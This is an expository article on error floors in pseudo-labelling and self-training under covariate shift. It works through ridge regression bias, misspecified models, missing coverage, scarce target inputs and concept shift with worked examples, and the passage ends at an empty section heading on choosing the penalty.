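# Error floors in pseudo-labelling and self-training under covariate shift

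## What are pseudo-labelling, covariate shift and an error floor?

Pseudo-labelling is a way to train a predictive model for a population where the outcomes of interest haven't been recorded. An analyst fits one model on data from another population, where the outcomes have been recorded, uses it to predict the missing outcomes, and then trains a second model on those predictions as though they were observations. This takes little effort and often works well. But the second model can learn the first model's mistakes, and under some conditions those mistakes stay about the same size however much data the first model is trained on. The error that remains is called an error floor.

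Many such cases arise in medicine. A health system may want to know which of its patients have a high risk of an adverse outcome, when the only records that include the outcome come from a trial or research cohort elsewhere. Steingrimsson, Gatsonis and Dahabreh (2021), in *Transporting a prediction model for use in a new target population*, study this setting, where covariates (age, diagnoses, test results) and outcomes are available for a sample from one population, but only covariates are available for a sample from the other. The second sample may lack outcomes because measuring them requires a specialised assessment, or because follow-up stopped too early.

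The two populations can differ a good deal. The Computational Barthel Index Tool, a clinical prediction model named after a score of independence in everyday activities, was developed on a mostly male cohort of US veterans. *External validation and adaptation of the Computational Barthel Index Tool* describes applying it to 843,836 nursing-home patients, who were older and mostly women. Those researchers had outcomes to check the model against, but many hospitals do not, and collecting new labels can be slow and expensive, as Tuwani and Beam (2023) point out in *Safe and reliable transport of prediction models to new healthcare settings*.

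### Source, target and covariate shift

The source is the population with labelled examples, and it provides n pairs (xᵢ, yᵢ) of an input and its label. The target is the population for which the analyst wants predictions but sees only inputs. The regression function f*(x) is the true mean label among all cases with input x, and it is what a model should recover.

Covariate shift means that the inputs are distributed differently in source and target, but the distribution of the label given the input is the same in both. The nursing home may have far more 85-year-old women than the veterans' cohort, but under covariate shift an 85-year-old woman with a given record faces the same risk in either place. This assumption can fail, and nobody can check it directly without target labels. Ploddi, Martin and colleagues (2026), in *Scoping review of methodology for aiding generalisability and transportability*,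 mention hospitals whose record systems use different coding definitions. The same entry then describes different patients, so the relationship between input and outcome may also differ.

Steingrimsson and colleagues add a coverage condition, which requires that any input that can occur in the target can also occur in the source. Otherwise, the source data would provide no direct evidence about part of the target. Wang (2024), in *Pseudo-Labeling for Kernel Ridge Regression under Covariate Shift*, uses a weaker condition but assumes that f* belongs to a known class of functions, so that labels at some inputs provide information about f* at others.

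### Target error and label noise

The target error of a model f is the mean squared difference between its predictions and the true means, taken over target inputs:

target error = E[(f(X) − f*(X))²], with X drawn from the target.

Target error differs from the squared error against actual outcomes. Suppose that 30 in every 100 patients with a certain record return to hospital within a month. The best possible prediction for them is 0.3, but each patient either returns (1) or does not (0), so even this prediction has a mean squared error of 0.21. A model that predicts 0.4 has an error of 0.22, of which only 0.01 is target error. The other 0.21 is label noise, which no method can remove because it comes from the outcomes themselves. An error curve measured against actual outcomes therefore flattens out above zero if the labels are noisy, and you can't tell from this flattening whether target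 error has a floor.

### Bias, variance and rates

Repeating a study many times, each time with a fresh source sample of size n, would produce different fitted models. Their variance at an input is the spread of their predictions around the average prediction, and their bias is the gap between that average and f*. The expected target error is the sum of squared bias and variance, averaged over target inputs.

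A method is consistent if its target error goes to zero as n grows. More data usually reduces variance, because noise in individual labels averages out, but it doesn't necessarily reduce bias.

Statisticians use the minimax rate to describe how fast error can fall as data grows, which consistency leaves open. For a class of possible truths, such as all functions on an interval up to a certain steepness, the minimax rate is the fastest rate at which any method can reduce its worst-case error over that class. Rates often take the form n⁻ʳ, where n is the number of data points. With r = 2/3, a typical value for functions of one variable with a bounded average squared slope, ten times as much data cuts the error by a factor of about 4.6.

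Covariate shift alone does not prevent target error from falling quickly as the sample grows. Tian's lecture slides, *Lecture 3* (2024), show that when a linear model contains the true function, ordinary least squares fitted to n source samples has a target error that falls as 1/n.

### Ridge regression

Ridge regression is the standard setting for exact results on error floors. It fits a linear model by choosing the coefficient vector θ that minimises

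(1/n) Σᵢ (⟨xᵢ, θ⟩ − yᵢ)² + λ‖θ‖².

Here ⟨xᵢ, θ⟩ is the model's prediction at xᵢ, and ‖θ‖² is the sum of the squared coefficients. The first term is smaller when the predictions are closer to the labels. The second, weighted by the penalty λ > 0, shrinks the coefficients towards zero. A larger λ makes the fit less sensitive to noise (less variance) but moves it further from the truth on average (more bias).

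Kernel ridge regression does the same after replacing each input with a large, possibly infinite, set of features computed from it. The fit can still be computed because the solution is always a weighted sum of n known functions, one for each source example. With a suitable kernel (the function that encodes the features), the penalty is easy to interpret. In one of Wang's examples, it is λ times the integral of the squared slope, so a heavy penalty produces a flat curve.

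Wang ran this version on a simulated problem with f*(x) = cos(2πx) − 1 for x between 0 and 1. Five-sixths of the source inputs fell in the left half of the interval and five-sixths of the target inputs in the right half. With 250 labelled source examples and a penalty of 0.0032, the fitted curves had a mean squared error of 0.013 over source inputs and 0.024 over target inputs. Both errors compare the same curves with the same f*, so they differ only because the source and target inputs are distributed differently. Quadrupling the penalty raised the errors to 0.046 and 0.100.

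### Three uses of a source-trained model

In pseudo-labelling, the model fitted on source labels is the teacher. The analyst evaluates it at the target inputs, attaches each prediction to its input as a pseudo-label, and trains a student on the resulting pairs. A student can be worth having for several reasons: it may be faster or easier to interpret than the teacher, or better suited to the target inputs. Its pseudo-labels can even be better training material than real labels, because a good teacher has already averaged out much of the noise. (Wang puts pseudo-labels to a different purpose, as a yardstick for choosing among models already fitted on source data.)

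Self-training repeats this process, with each student labelling the data that a new student learns from in the next round. In deep learning, a single network often plays both roles, repeatedly relabelling the unlabelled data while it trains.

Plug-in estimation uses the teacher's predictions directly, without training a student. The analyst wants one number, such as the average outcome in the target, and computes it by averaging the teacher's predictions over the target inputs as if they were true. *Comparing Lung Cancer Screening Strategies in a Nationally Representative US Population* estimates this kind of quantity. It combines outcomes from a screening trial with data from a national health survey, which supplies only covariates, to estimate the effects of screening in the population that the survey represents. A plug-in estimate can be accurate even when the individual predictions are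 poor, because predictions that are too high can cancel others that are too low, but errors in the same direction do not cancel.

In classification, pseudo-labels can be hard or soft. A hard label is the class to which the teacher assigns the highest probability, and a soft label is the probability itself. If a teacher correctly estimates a patient's risk at 60%, the soft label is 0.6 and the hard label is 1. A student that reproduces the hard label has a squared error of 0.16 against the true risk at that input, even though the teacher was correct. This does little harm when the goal is only to pick the more likely class, but it matters when the goal is to estimate the probability. *Pseudo-Labeling for Unsupervised Domain Adaptation with Kernel GLMs* (Weill and Wang, 2026) uses soft labels for this reason. In regression the choice hardly arises, since the teacher's predictions are already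 real numbers. Training a student directly on real-valued or probabilistic pseudo-labels is called soft matching.

### Fixed estimators and the two error curves

A fixed estimator is a fitting procedure whose penalty, size or design does not change as n grows. The analyst still refits it when new source examples arrive, so its coefficients change and its variance falls. It differs from a frozen model, which nobody refits and which new data therefore cannot improve.

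*Residual-as-Teacher* (Yamamoto and Wainwright, 2026) illustrates the idea with three teachers whose limits more training data would not change: boosted trees limited to eight rounds and a depth of two, kernel ridge regression with a penalty of 3, and a neural network with ten hidden units.

In ridge regression, the effect of a constant λ depends on how the objective is scaled. The first term in the formula above is an average, so a constant λ has the same weight relative to the data at n = 100 as at n = 1,000,000. Some software minimises the sum of squared errors instead. A constant λ is then equivalent to a penalty of λ/n on the averaged scale, which shrinks as n grows, so the estimator is not fixed in the relevant sense.

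On a log-log plot of target error against n, an error that falls as a power of n gives a straight line sloping downwards. An error with a floor follows a similar line at first, then levels off. If one method has error n^(−2/3) and another has error n^(−2/3) + 0.005, their errors at a thousand examples are 0.010 and 0.015, which a noisy experiment might not distinguish. At a million examples, they are 0.0001 and 0.0051.

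Yamamoto and Wainwright found both shapes in simulations. Students that matched a fixed teacher's predictions levelled off, while students that repeatedly used the same kind of teacher to correct their own errors kept improving. A flat stretch in a plot suggests a floor, but establishing one also takes a mathematical argument about the limit, because an error proportional to n^(−0.1) falls by only about a fifth with each tenfold increase in data and still goes to zero.

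The error floor concerns labelled source examples. Unlabelled target inputs are a separate resource, and under soft matching, adding more of them mainly gives the student more inputs on which to copy the teacher.

### Where the terms come from

The usual reference for covariate shift is Hidetoshi Shimodaira's *Improving predictive inference under covariate shift by weighting the log-likelihood function* (2001, though later papers generally date it to 2000). Shimodaira studied models too simple to represent the true relationship between inputs and outputs. With such a model, the best fit to the source is not the best fit to the target, so Shimodaira proposed weighting each source example by the density ratio, which is the target density of its input divided by the source density.

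Pseudo-labels came from deep learning work on a problem without any shift. In *Pseudo-Label*, Lee (2013) trained a network on a few labelled images of handwritten digits and many unlabelled ones from the same collection. He used the network's most probable class for each unlabelled image as a hard label and recomputed it at every weight update. With 600 labelled images, test error fell from 8.57% to 5.03%. *A Review of Pseudo-Labeling for Computer Vision* (2024) credits this paper with the first use of the method in deep learning for vision. Training one model on another's outputs is older. Yamamoto and Wainwright trace it to the 1990s, when Breiman and Shang fitted a single decision tree to the predictions of an ensemble.

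The term "confirmation bias" comes from psychology, and its meaning has shifted with use. In *Mean teachers are better role models*, Tarvainen and Valpola (2017) applied it to a network that generates its own training targets and can't learn anything new if wrong targets get too much weight. In *Pseudo-Labeling and Confirmation Bias in Deep Semi-Supervised Learning*, Arazo, Ortego and colleagues (2019) used it to mean overfitting to incorrect pseudo-labels. Both uses describe a loop in which a model's errors feed back into its own training. Yamamoto and Wainwright use the term more broadly, for any persistent error that a student inherits from its teacher, even in a single pass.

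## Why does more labelled source data not remove the error?

An error floor appears even in ridge regression with a single coefficient. Suppose labels follow y = θx + noise, where the true coefficient θ is 1 and the noise has mean zero and variance 1. Let s be the average of x² over the source inputs, and t the average of x² over the target inputs. These averages, called second moments, measure how far inputs typically lie from zero. They are the only features of the two input distributions that affect target error in this model, and neither changes as the number n of labelled source examples grows.

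### A floor in one coefficient

To isolate the effect of the penalty, start with labels that contain no noise, so that yᵢ = xᵢ. A teacher with coefficient c then misses each label by (c − 1)xᵢ, and ridge regression picks the c that minimises

s(c − 1)² + λc².

The solution is c = s/(s + λ), which is below the true value of 1 for any positive λ. The fit is perfect at c = 1, but lowering c slightly barely worsens the fit and noticeably reduces the penalty. The sample size n does not appear in the solution, so a larger sample with the same s gives the same c.

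Noise in the labels adds a random error to c, with mean zero and variance s/(n(s + λ)²). An error of e in the coefficient becomes an error of ex in the prediction at x, so the expected target error is t times the expected squared error in c:

target error = t(λ/(s + λ))² + st/(n(s + λ)²).

The first term is the squared bias, which is the error floor. The second is the variance, which falls as 1/n. For other values of θ and the noise variance σ², the floor scales with θ² and the variance term with σ².

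With λ = 0.1, the formula gives these errors for three pairs of source and target:

| | No shift (s = 1, t = 1) | Harmful shift (s = 0.25, t = 4) | Helpful shift (s = 4, t = 0.25) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noise-free coefficient | 0.909 | 0.714 | 0.976 |
| Target error at n = 10 | 0.091 | 1.143 | 0.0061 |
| Target error at n = 100 | 0.0165 | 0.408 | 0.00074 |
| Target error at n = 1,000 | 0.0091 | 0.335 | 0.00021 |
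| Target error at n = 10,000 | 0.0083 | 0.327 | 0.00015 |
| Floor | 0.0083 | 0.327 | 0.00015 |

Squared bias overtakes variance at n = s/λ², which is 100 examples without shift, 25 under the harmful shift and 400 under the helpful one. The error at that point is twice the floor, so more data can at most halve it. The target second moment t multiplies both terms and cancels, so where the curve starts to flatten depends on the source and not the target. It flattens at a smaller n when x varies little in the source.

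In this model the error is smallest at λ = 1/n, so 0.1 is the best penalty for ten examples. The floor comes from keeping the penalty at 0.1 as the data accumulate. *Ridge*, in the Python library scikit-learn, has a default penalty of 1 with the summed objective, which is equivalent to λ = 1/n here, so an analyst who keeps the default will not see this floor.

### What a student does to the teacher's error

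The teacher's pseudo-label at a target input x is cx. A student with ridge penalty γ, fitted to these pseudo-labels, faces the same kind of problem as the teacher did, with c in place of the true coefficient and t in place of s. Its coefficient is

c × t/(t + γ).

The student reproduces the teacher exactly when γ = 0 and shrinks the coefficient a second time when γ is positive. Without shift, a student penalty of 0.1 lowers the noise-free coefficient from 0.909 to 0.826 and raises the floor from 0.0083 to 0.030.

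The student can undo the teacher's shrinkage only if its factor t/(t + γ) is greater than 1, which requires a negative penalty, γ = −tλ/(s + λ). *Optimal Ridge Regularization for Out-of-Distribution Prediction* (Patil, Du and Tibshirani, 2024) proves that a negative penalty can be optimal for a single ridge fit under covariate shift when there are more coefficients than examples. In the one-coefficient model, though, a negative student penalty would only cancel the teacher's penalty, which the analyst could reduce directly.

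A student can still beat its teacher when noise is the larger problem. In this example, a teacher fitted to fewer than ten source examples has too little shrinkage for its noise, so a small positive γ reduces the variance by more than it adds in squared bias. Beyond ten examples, every positive γ increases the error. *Prediction-Only Distillation in Linear and Logistic Regression* (2026) likewise notes that a student trained only on a teacher's predictions can outperform the teacher but is not guaranteed to. The classification gains it cites also come from reducing the effect of noise, since students trained on soft labels can tolerate higher rates of label noise.

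### The exact error for a wider class of teachers

Yamamoto and Wainwright extend the calculation to any teacher that is linear in the labels, meaning that each pseudo-label is a weighted sum of the source labels, with weights that depend only on the inputs. Kernel ridge regression has this form, and so does the Nadaraya–Watson smoother, which predicts with a weighted average of nearby labels. Boosted trees generally don't have this form, because the labels also determine where the trees split.

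The student in their Proposition 2 is kernel ridge regression with penalty γ, fitted to pseudo-labels at m target inputs. The proposition assumes that f* is a weighted sum of the student's own building blocks, which are kernel functions centred on the target inputs. Write θ* for the true weights in that sum. Since the student could represent f* perfectly, a floor in this setting cannot come from a student that is too simple. The expected squared error, averaged over the m target inputs, is

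(1/m)‖(K − A)θ* + mγB⁻¹Aθ*‖² + (σ²/m)‖KB⁻¹T‖²,

where ‖·‖² is the sum of squared entries. The four matrices have the following meanings:

- T is the teacher. It turns the n source labels into m pseudo-labels, and each of its rows holds the weights for one target input.
- K holds the kernel's similarity between every pair of target inputs. Multiplying it by θ* gives the true means at those inputs.
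- A is the teacher applied to noise-free source data. It is the product of T and the matrix of similarities between source and target inputs, and Aθ* is the list of pseudo-labels that the teacher would produce if the source labels had no noise.
- B is K with mγ added along the diagonal, which is how the student's penalty enters. The product KB⁻¹ turns a list of pseudo-labels into the student's predictions.

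Yamamoto and Wainwright call the vector (K − A)θ* the shift bias. It is the gap between the true means and the teacher's noise-free predictions, and it doesn't depend on the student's penalty. They call the vector mγB⁻¹Aθ* the ridge bias. It is what the student's penalty removes from the teacher's noise-free predictions. The last term is the variance, which comes from label noise passing through the teacher and then the student. It normally shrinks as n grows, because the teacher spreads its weights over more labels.

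In the one-coefficient model without shift, with both penalties at 0.1, the shift bias accounts for 0.091 of the shortfall in the coefficient and the ridge bias for 0.083. Squaring their sum, 0.174, gives the floor of 0.030. As γ goes to zero, the ridge bias disappears but the shift bias remains.

The two biases always have the same sign in the one-coefficient model, so the student's bias can never offset the teacher's. With several correlated inputs, the student's bias can sometimes offset the teacher's. Suppose that the truth is x₂ − x₁ and that x₁ hardly varies in the source. A ridge teacher then shrinks the coefficient of x₁ almost to zero and predicts roughly x₂. If x₁ and x₂ are always equal in the target, the correct prediction there is 0, and a heavily penalised student gets closer to it than the teacher does. The student's penalty helps only because the truth on the target happens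 to be closer to zero than the teacher's predictions. In their proof that soft matching has a floor, Yamamoto and Wainwright exclude such cases by assuming that the source and target second-moment matrices have the same principal directions.

The formula also covers floors that do not come from a ridge penalty. Suppose that f*(x) = x², the source inputs are evenly spread, and a Nadaraya–Watson teacher predicts at x with the plain average of all source labels within 0.3 of x. Because the curve bends upwards, this average is too high by 0.03 at every x away from the edges of the source range. More data makes the average less noisy but does not remove the excess, so the target error levels off at 0.03² = 0.0009. The floor is the same for any target distribution within that interior, including one identical to the source.

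### What covariate shift contributes

In the one-coefficient model, the error floor comes from the penalty, not from covariate shift as the name "shift bias" suggests. Removing the shift but keeping the penalty leaves a floor of 0.0083. With the harmful shift but no penalty, the target error is t/(ns), or 16/n, which falls to 0.0016 at ten thousand examples and continues towards zero. Yamamoto and Wainwright attribute the floor in one of their simulations to distribution shift, but soft matching also levels off in the panel where source and target have the same distribution.

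*Maximum Likelihood Estimation is All You Need for Well-Specified Covariate Shift* (2023) extends the result for the unpenalised fit to a large set of problems in which the model contains the truth. Maximum likelihood on source data alone then has the same 1/n rate, up to logarithmic factors, as ordinary least squares in a linear model. The shift affects only the constant in front of 1/n, which is large when the source provides little information about the parameters that matter most for target predictions. In the one-coefficient model this constant is t/s. The paper also proves that no other method can improve on the rate by more than a constant factor.

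The fixed penalty therefore creates the floor and the shift rescales it, so "teacher bias on the target" would be a better name for the quantity than "shift bias". The exception is an input direction that is absent from the source. If s = 0, the source data contain no information about θ, the ridge coefficient is 0 for any positive penalty, and the target error equals t at every sample size. Removing the penalty would not fix this error, because the source does not cover that direction.

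Rescaling can still account for most of a floor's size. If the analyst in the harmful case could fit the same model, with the same penalty of 0.1, to labelled target data, the second moment of the training inputs would be 4 instead of 0.25, and the floor would be 0.0024. Training on the source raises the floor to 0.327, about 137 times as much. *TRACE* (2026) describes the same interaction in a ridge model with many coefficients, where the source and target inputs have different means. It compares the model that minimises the expected penalised loss on the source with the one that minimises it on the target, so neither contains any sampling error. The two models differ because the shift in the mean interacts with the penalty. With no penalty, both would recover the true coefficients.

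### Why rare directions suffer most

With many coefficients, the penalty shrinks some more than others. Hastie (2020), in *Ridge Regularization*, shows this using the principal components of the training data, which are uncorrelated combinations of the inputs ordered by how much they vary. The less the training data vary along a component, the more ridge regression shrinks the true coefficient along it. The error at a new input then depends on how far that input extends along the heavily shrunk components.

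If the source and target have the same principal directions, the total floor is simply a sum of one-coefficient floors:

floor = Σₖ tₖ(λ/(sₖ + λ))²θₖ²,

where sₖ, tₖ and θₖ are the source second moment, the target second moment and the true coefficient in direction k. This is the squared shift bias that Yamamoto and Wainwright use in their proof. A direction contributes most when it is rare in the source, common in the target and important for the label.

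Low source variation in a direction usually raises the floor more than high target variation does. When sₖ is much larger than λ, a direction with a tenth of the source variation contributes about a hundred times as much to the floor, whereas one with ten times the target variation contributes only ten times as much. The increase from low source variation is limited because the teacher can't lose more than the whole coefficient. Once sₖ is far below λ, the teacher's predictions already omit nearly all of the direction's effect, and its contribution to the floor depends mainly on the target variation.

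For a yes/no input, the second moment is the share of people for whom the answer is yes. Suppose, for example, that a diagnosis raises a patient's expected score by 9 points, that the expected score is otherwise zero, and that 5% of source patients and 60% of target patients have the diagnosis. With λ = 0.1, the noise-free teacher retains 0.05/(0.05 + 0.1), or one third, of the effect, so it predicts 3 points instead of 9 for each patient with the diagnosis. The resulting mean squared error is 1.8 over source patients and 21.6 over target patients. The error for each diagnosed patient is the same in both groups, but the diagnosis is twelve times as common among target patients.

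A source sample of a million would include 50,000 diagnosed patients, enough to measure a 9-point effect precisely, but the teacher would still predict about 3. When ridge regression averages the squared error over patients, the amount of shrinkage depends on the size of the penalty relative to the share of patients with the diagnosis, which is 5% at any sample size.

When the principal directions differ between source and target, the floor no longer splits into separate pieces, but an exact expression still exists. Patil and colleagues derive the limiting error of ridge regression when the number of coefficients p and the sample size n grow together, with arbitrary second-moment matrices Σ for the source and Σ₀ for the target. The penalty that acts on the coefficients in their formula is an effective one, μ, which exceeds λ because having few examples per coefficient has a shrinking effect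 of its own. If the source inputs are uncorrelated with variance 1 and λ = 0.1, μ is about 0.174 with two examples per coefficient and 0.105 with twenty. More data therefore does remove some of the bias at first. As the number of examples per coefficient grows further, μ settles at λ, and the squared bias approaches

λ²β⊤(Σ + λI)⁻¹Σ₀(Σ + λI)⁻¹β,

where β is the vector of true coefficients. With a single coefficient equal to 1, this is t(λ/(s + λ))² again. The target distribution appears only in the middle, through Σ₀, and the factor λ² in front makes the whole expression zero when there is no penalty, provided that the source inputs vary in every direction.

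## Which other errors also stop falling as source data grows?

Target error can level off even when the teacher has no penalty. The model may be too simple for f*, the source may lack some of the target's inputs, the analyst may have too few target inputs, or the same input may lead to different labels in the two populations. Each of these problems can produce a curve like that of a fixed penalty, but reducing the penalty fixes none of them.

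### A model that is too simple

Suppose f*(x) = x², source inputs are uniform on [0, 2], and target inputs are uniform on [1, 2]. We fit a straight line to the source data by ordinary least squares. As n grows, the noise averages out and the fitted line approaches the one closest to x² in mean square over the source inputs. This limiting line has slope 2, which is the covariance of x and x² (2/3) divided by the variance of x (1/3). It passes through the point of means, (1, 4/3), so its equation is y = 2x − 2/3.

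The gap between the truth and this line is (x − 1)² − 1/3, so the line is 1/3 too high at x = 1 and 2/3 too low at x = 2. The average squared gap over the target inputs is 4/45, or about 0.089, and more source data does not reduce it.

The best line for the target is 3x − 13/6, which has an error of 1/180. This part of the 16/180 floor comes from curvature that no line can follow. The other 15/180 arises because half the source inputs lie below 1, where the curve is flatter, and they lower the slope of the fitted line. Comparing source and target error would not reveal this, because the fitted line, 2x − 2/3, has the same error of 4/45 on both.

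When a model does not contain the truth, its fit approaches what statisticians call "pseudo-true" parameters, here a slope of 2 and an intercept of −2/3. *Estimating the logistic regression equation when the model is incorrect* (2026) calls them "least false" and shows that maximum likelihood approaches the parameters whose predicted probabilities are closest to the true ones, on average over the sampled inputs. Because this average depends on which inputs are common, source and target can have different pseudo-true parameters. They coincide when the model contains f*, and Shimodaira's *Improving predictive inference under covariate shift by weighting the log-likelihood function* shows that ordinary maximum likelihood is then optimal in large samples. When they differ, density-ratio weights make the fit approach the target's parameters.

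The error also depends on the range of the inputs. For f*(x) = x² and uniform inputs on an interval of length L, the best line has an error of L⁴/180, so halving the range cuts the error by a factor of sixteen. A model can therefore look nearly correct because its inputs cover a narrow range, as *Models as Approximations I* (2014) warns.

A student that copies the line 2x − 2/3 has the same error floor of 4/45, however flexible it is. If a flexible teacher instead learns x² accurately and a straight-line student fits the teacher's pseudo-labels at the target inputs, the student approaches 3x − 13/6 and the floor drops to 1/180.

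The error floor can be much higher than the error of the best function in the model class. *Mitigating Covariate Shift in Misspecified Regression with Applications to Reinforcement Learning* (Amortila, Cao and Krishnamurthy, 2024) proves this with a class of only two functions. Suppose that g is wrong by 0.1 at every input, while h is exactly right for 96% of source inputs and wrong by slightly less than 0.5 for the other 4%. The mean squared source error is 0.01 for g and slightly less for h, so least squares with unlimited data selects h. If the target consists entirely of inputs from the 4%, the target error is almost 0.25 for h but still 0.01 for g. The error of h is then almost 25 times that of g, and 25 is the density ratio, 1/0.04. Up to a constant, least squares can multiply the squared error of a function like g by at most the largest density ratio.

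Amortila and colleagues propose a remedy that requires no information about the target. Their method, disagreement-based regression, compares two functions only at source inputs where their predictions differ by at least a set threshold. In this example, a threshold of 0.3 leaves only the 4%, where g is clearly better. The method's remaining error is proportional to 0.1², whatever the density ratio. The threshold must be at least three times the largest error of the best function in the class, so the analyst needs some idea of how large that error is. An extension adapts to the error when it is unknown.

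Source labels are enough to test whether a model is too simple. In *Models as Approximations II*, Buja, Berk and colleagues (2016) call a coefficient well specified if it does not depend on the distribution of the inputs. The analyst can check this by reweighting the source inputs, refitting the model, and seeing whether the coefficient changes by more than sampling noise would explain. In the straight-line example, refitting to the source inputs above 1 raises the slope from 2 to 3. Buja and colleagues applied the test to counts of homeless people in Los Angeles census tracts. The coefficient for the percentage of minority residents was negative when the weights favoured tracts with low percentages and positive when they favoured tracts with high ones. The coefficient for industrial land use was the most stable.

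This test works best without a penalty. The ridge coefficient usually changes with the weights even when the true relationship is linear, because shrinkage depends on how much the weighted inputs vary. If reweighting changes the coefficients with the penalty but not without it, the penalty is the more likely cause. Stable coefficients do not prove that the model is correct, because other weights might have changed them and the test applies only to the range of inputs that the source covers.

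### Inputs that the source never produces

Suppose that source inputs are uniform on [0, 1] and target inputs are uniform on [0, 2]. Consider two possible truths:

- f₁(x) = x everywhere.
- f₂(x) = x up to x = 1, and 2 − x beyond it.

If the noise is the same, f₁ and f₂ produce source data with the same distribution, so no method can distinguish them at any n. Predicting x everywhere gives a target error of 0 if f₁ is true and 2/3 if f₂ is true. The safest choice is to predict 1, halfway between f₁ and f₂, for every input above 1. This gives an error of 1/6 in either case, and no method can guarantee less.

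An assumption about f* can narrow the possibilities. If f* is a straight line, it must be f₁. If the analyst assumes only that the slope stays between −1 and 1, both truths remain possible, but the error from predicting 1 can't exceed 1/6 for any function that meets the condition. The analyst can't use the source data to check either assumption beyond x = 1, so the assumption needs other support, such as knowledge of the biology.

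Rare inputs are less of a problem than absent ones. If one in a thousand source inputs falls above 1, and these inputs are spread across that whole range, a million source examples include about a thousand labels there. A sufficiently flexible method can then distinguish f₁ from f₂, so its error falls slowly instead of levelling off.

Inputs absent from the source also limit what the covariate-shift assumption means. Chen and Xia (2026), in *General Quantification of Covariate and Concept Shifts*, point out that the source's label distribution is arbitrary wherever the source has no inputs, because any labels could be assigned there without changing the source population. The difference between source and target labels at such inputs is therefore undefined, and no sample can estimate it.

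A method can remain stable without solving this problem. *TILT* (Yamamoto and Wainwright, 2026) fits the sum of two functions to the source labels, penalises the second function at the target inputs, and uses only the first for prediction. The ideal second function stays bounded even when source and target do not overlap. But the method's guarantee covers a weighted error, in which a target input with source density p and target density q has weight p/(p + λq). Here λ is the strength of the penalty on the second function. The weight is zero where p is zero, so the guarantee does not limit errors at inputs the source does not cover.

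The analyst can look for gaps in coverage without labels, for example by training a classifier to tell source inputs from target inputs. Inputs that the classifier identifies as target with near certainty lie where source examples are scarce or absent. Comparing one variable at a time can miss gaps. For example, a source of older men and younger women covers both sexes and all ages but contains no older women.

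### Too few target inputs

Unlabelled target inputs are usually cheap, but they can be scarce when the target is a rare subgroup. In the method that Weill and Wang study, the analyst trains candidate models with different penalties on half of the source data, and uses the other half to train a model that supplies pseudo-labels at n₀ target inputs. The method selects the candidate that agrees best with these pseudo-labels. Ignoring constants and logarithmic factors, their upper bound on the excess risk, which for squared loss is proportional to target error, is

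n_eff^(−2α/(2α+1)) + 1/n₀.

Here n_eff is the effective sample size, roughly the number of labelled target examples that would be as useful as the n source examples. The constant α is larger for smoother classes of functions and equals 1 for functions of one variable with a bounded average squared slope. The second term does not depend on the amount of source data, and it dominates when n₀ is smaller than about n_eff^(2α/(2α+1)).

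With α = 1 and 10,000 source examples, the threshold is about 464 target inputs under a mild shift, where n_eff is close to n, and about 22 under a hard shift, where n_eff is close to √n. Scarce target inputs therefore matter more when the shift is mild, because the first term is already small. With 100 target inputs and a mild shift, increasing n from 10,000 to a million reduces the first term from 0.0022 to 0.0001, while the second stays at 0.01.

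This is only an upper bound, so the actual error may keep falling. Suppose there are two candidates, one of which approaches f* as n grows, while the other keeps a fixed bias that is non-zero at almost every input. Suppose also that the pseudo-labels approach f*. With enough source data, even one target input is then almost certainly enough to select the better candidate. The target error goes to zero, although the bound never falls below 1/n₀. The guarantee for TILT is also an upper bound, and it contains a similar term that shrinks only as the number of target inputs grows.

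However, a student can have a real floor of this kind. Suppose that f*(x) = x, that target inputs are uniform on [0, 1], and that the analyst has ten of them, one at the centre of each tenth of the interval. The teacher is perfect, and the student predicts the pseudo-label of the nearest observed input. The student's target error is 1/1,200, or about 0.0008, at every n, because it has no pseudo-labels between the ten inputs. Using the teacher directly would remove this error. The exact formula for soft matching in the previous section omits this error because Yamamoto and Wainwright measure error only at the observed target inputs.

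To check whether there are too few target inputs, the analyst can split them randomly in half, run the whole procedure on each half with the same source data, and compare the two sets of predictions. Large differences suggest that more target inputs would help.

### A different relationship between inputs and labels

Suppose the covariate-shift assumption fails for patients with a certain record. Among them, 30% of source patients return to hospital within a month, but only 20% of target patients do, because the target hospital sends a nurse to visit them at home. Patients with this record make up 40% of target patients, and source and target risks are equal for everyone else.

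With unlimited source data, an ideal teacher predicts 0.3 for the patients with this record. Its error against the true risks in the target is 0.4 × 0.1² = 0.004. This floor remains even if the inputs have the same distribution in both hospitals. Density-ratio weights cannot remove it, because the source patients with this record have a 30% risk whatever weight they receive.

Recording home visits as an input might restore the covariate-shift assumption, but it would help only if some source patients also received visits. Otherwise the analyst would have replaced the problem of a changed relationship between inputs and outcomes with a lack of source data on visited patients.

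Weill and Wang exclude changes of this kind from their guarantees, and note that a smaller penalty on the model that supplies the pseudo-labels cannot correct for them. They give a plausible example from Camelyon17, a collection of tissue images from several hospitals for detecting tumours. The hospitals used different scanners and stains, which may have changed both the mix of images and the relationship between an image and its label.

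A modest number of target labels can reveal such a change. In the readmission example, 200 labelled target patients with the record would give a risk estimate with a standard error of about 3 percentage points, small enough to detect a 10-point gap. The analyst should compare their outcomes with those of source patients who have the same record, not with the teacher's predictions, because a gap between outcomes and predictions could also come from a penalty or an overly simple model.

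| Cause | Does it need covariate shift? | Does more source data help? | What would help? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed penalty | No, but shift changes the size of the floor | Not once bias dominates | A penalty that shrinks as n grows |
| Model too simple | No, but shift can raise the floor | No, if the model stays the same | A richer model, or density-ratio weights for the part due to shift |
| Inputs missing from the source | Yes | Only if it comes from a population that includes them | Labels for those inputs, or a justified assumption about f* |
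| Too few target inputs | No | It does not reduce the 1/n₀ term in the bound | More unlabelled target inputs; for a student's floor, using the teacher directly |
| Different labels for the same input | No | No | Target labels, or a recorded input that explains the difference and varies in the source |

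## Does tuning the estimator remove the floor?

Tuning removes a floor that comes from a fixed penalty, provided the penalty shrinks at a suitable rate as the source sample grows. In the one-coefficient model with the harmful shift, a penalty of 0.1 kept the target error above 0.327 at every sample size. With λ = 1/n, the same formula gives an error of 0.154 at n = 100, 0.016 at 1,000 and 0.0016 at 10,000. The error of a student that reproduces this teacher also goes to zero. If the student has its own penalty γ, that has to shrink too. Even with a perfect teacher, holding γ at 0.1 would leave an error of 0.0024.

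Tuning the teacher can remove the floor, which is the main reason to attribute the floor to the fixed estimator rather than the pseudo-labels. If the teacher is consistent, its error shrinks as its sample grows, so the student inherits less of it. Yamamoto and Wainwright prove that soft matching has a floor when the teacher's penalty is fixed. In the same setting, soft matching with a suitably shrinking penalty achieves the same rate as their residual-correction method.

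The penalty is hard to choose without target labels. In a model with one coefficient, the analyst could set the penalty to zero, but kernel ridge regression with infinitely many features would then fit the noise. The penalty has to shrink as the sample grows, but not too fast, and the right rate depends on the shift.

### How small the penalty should be

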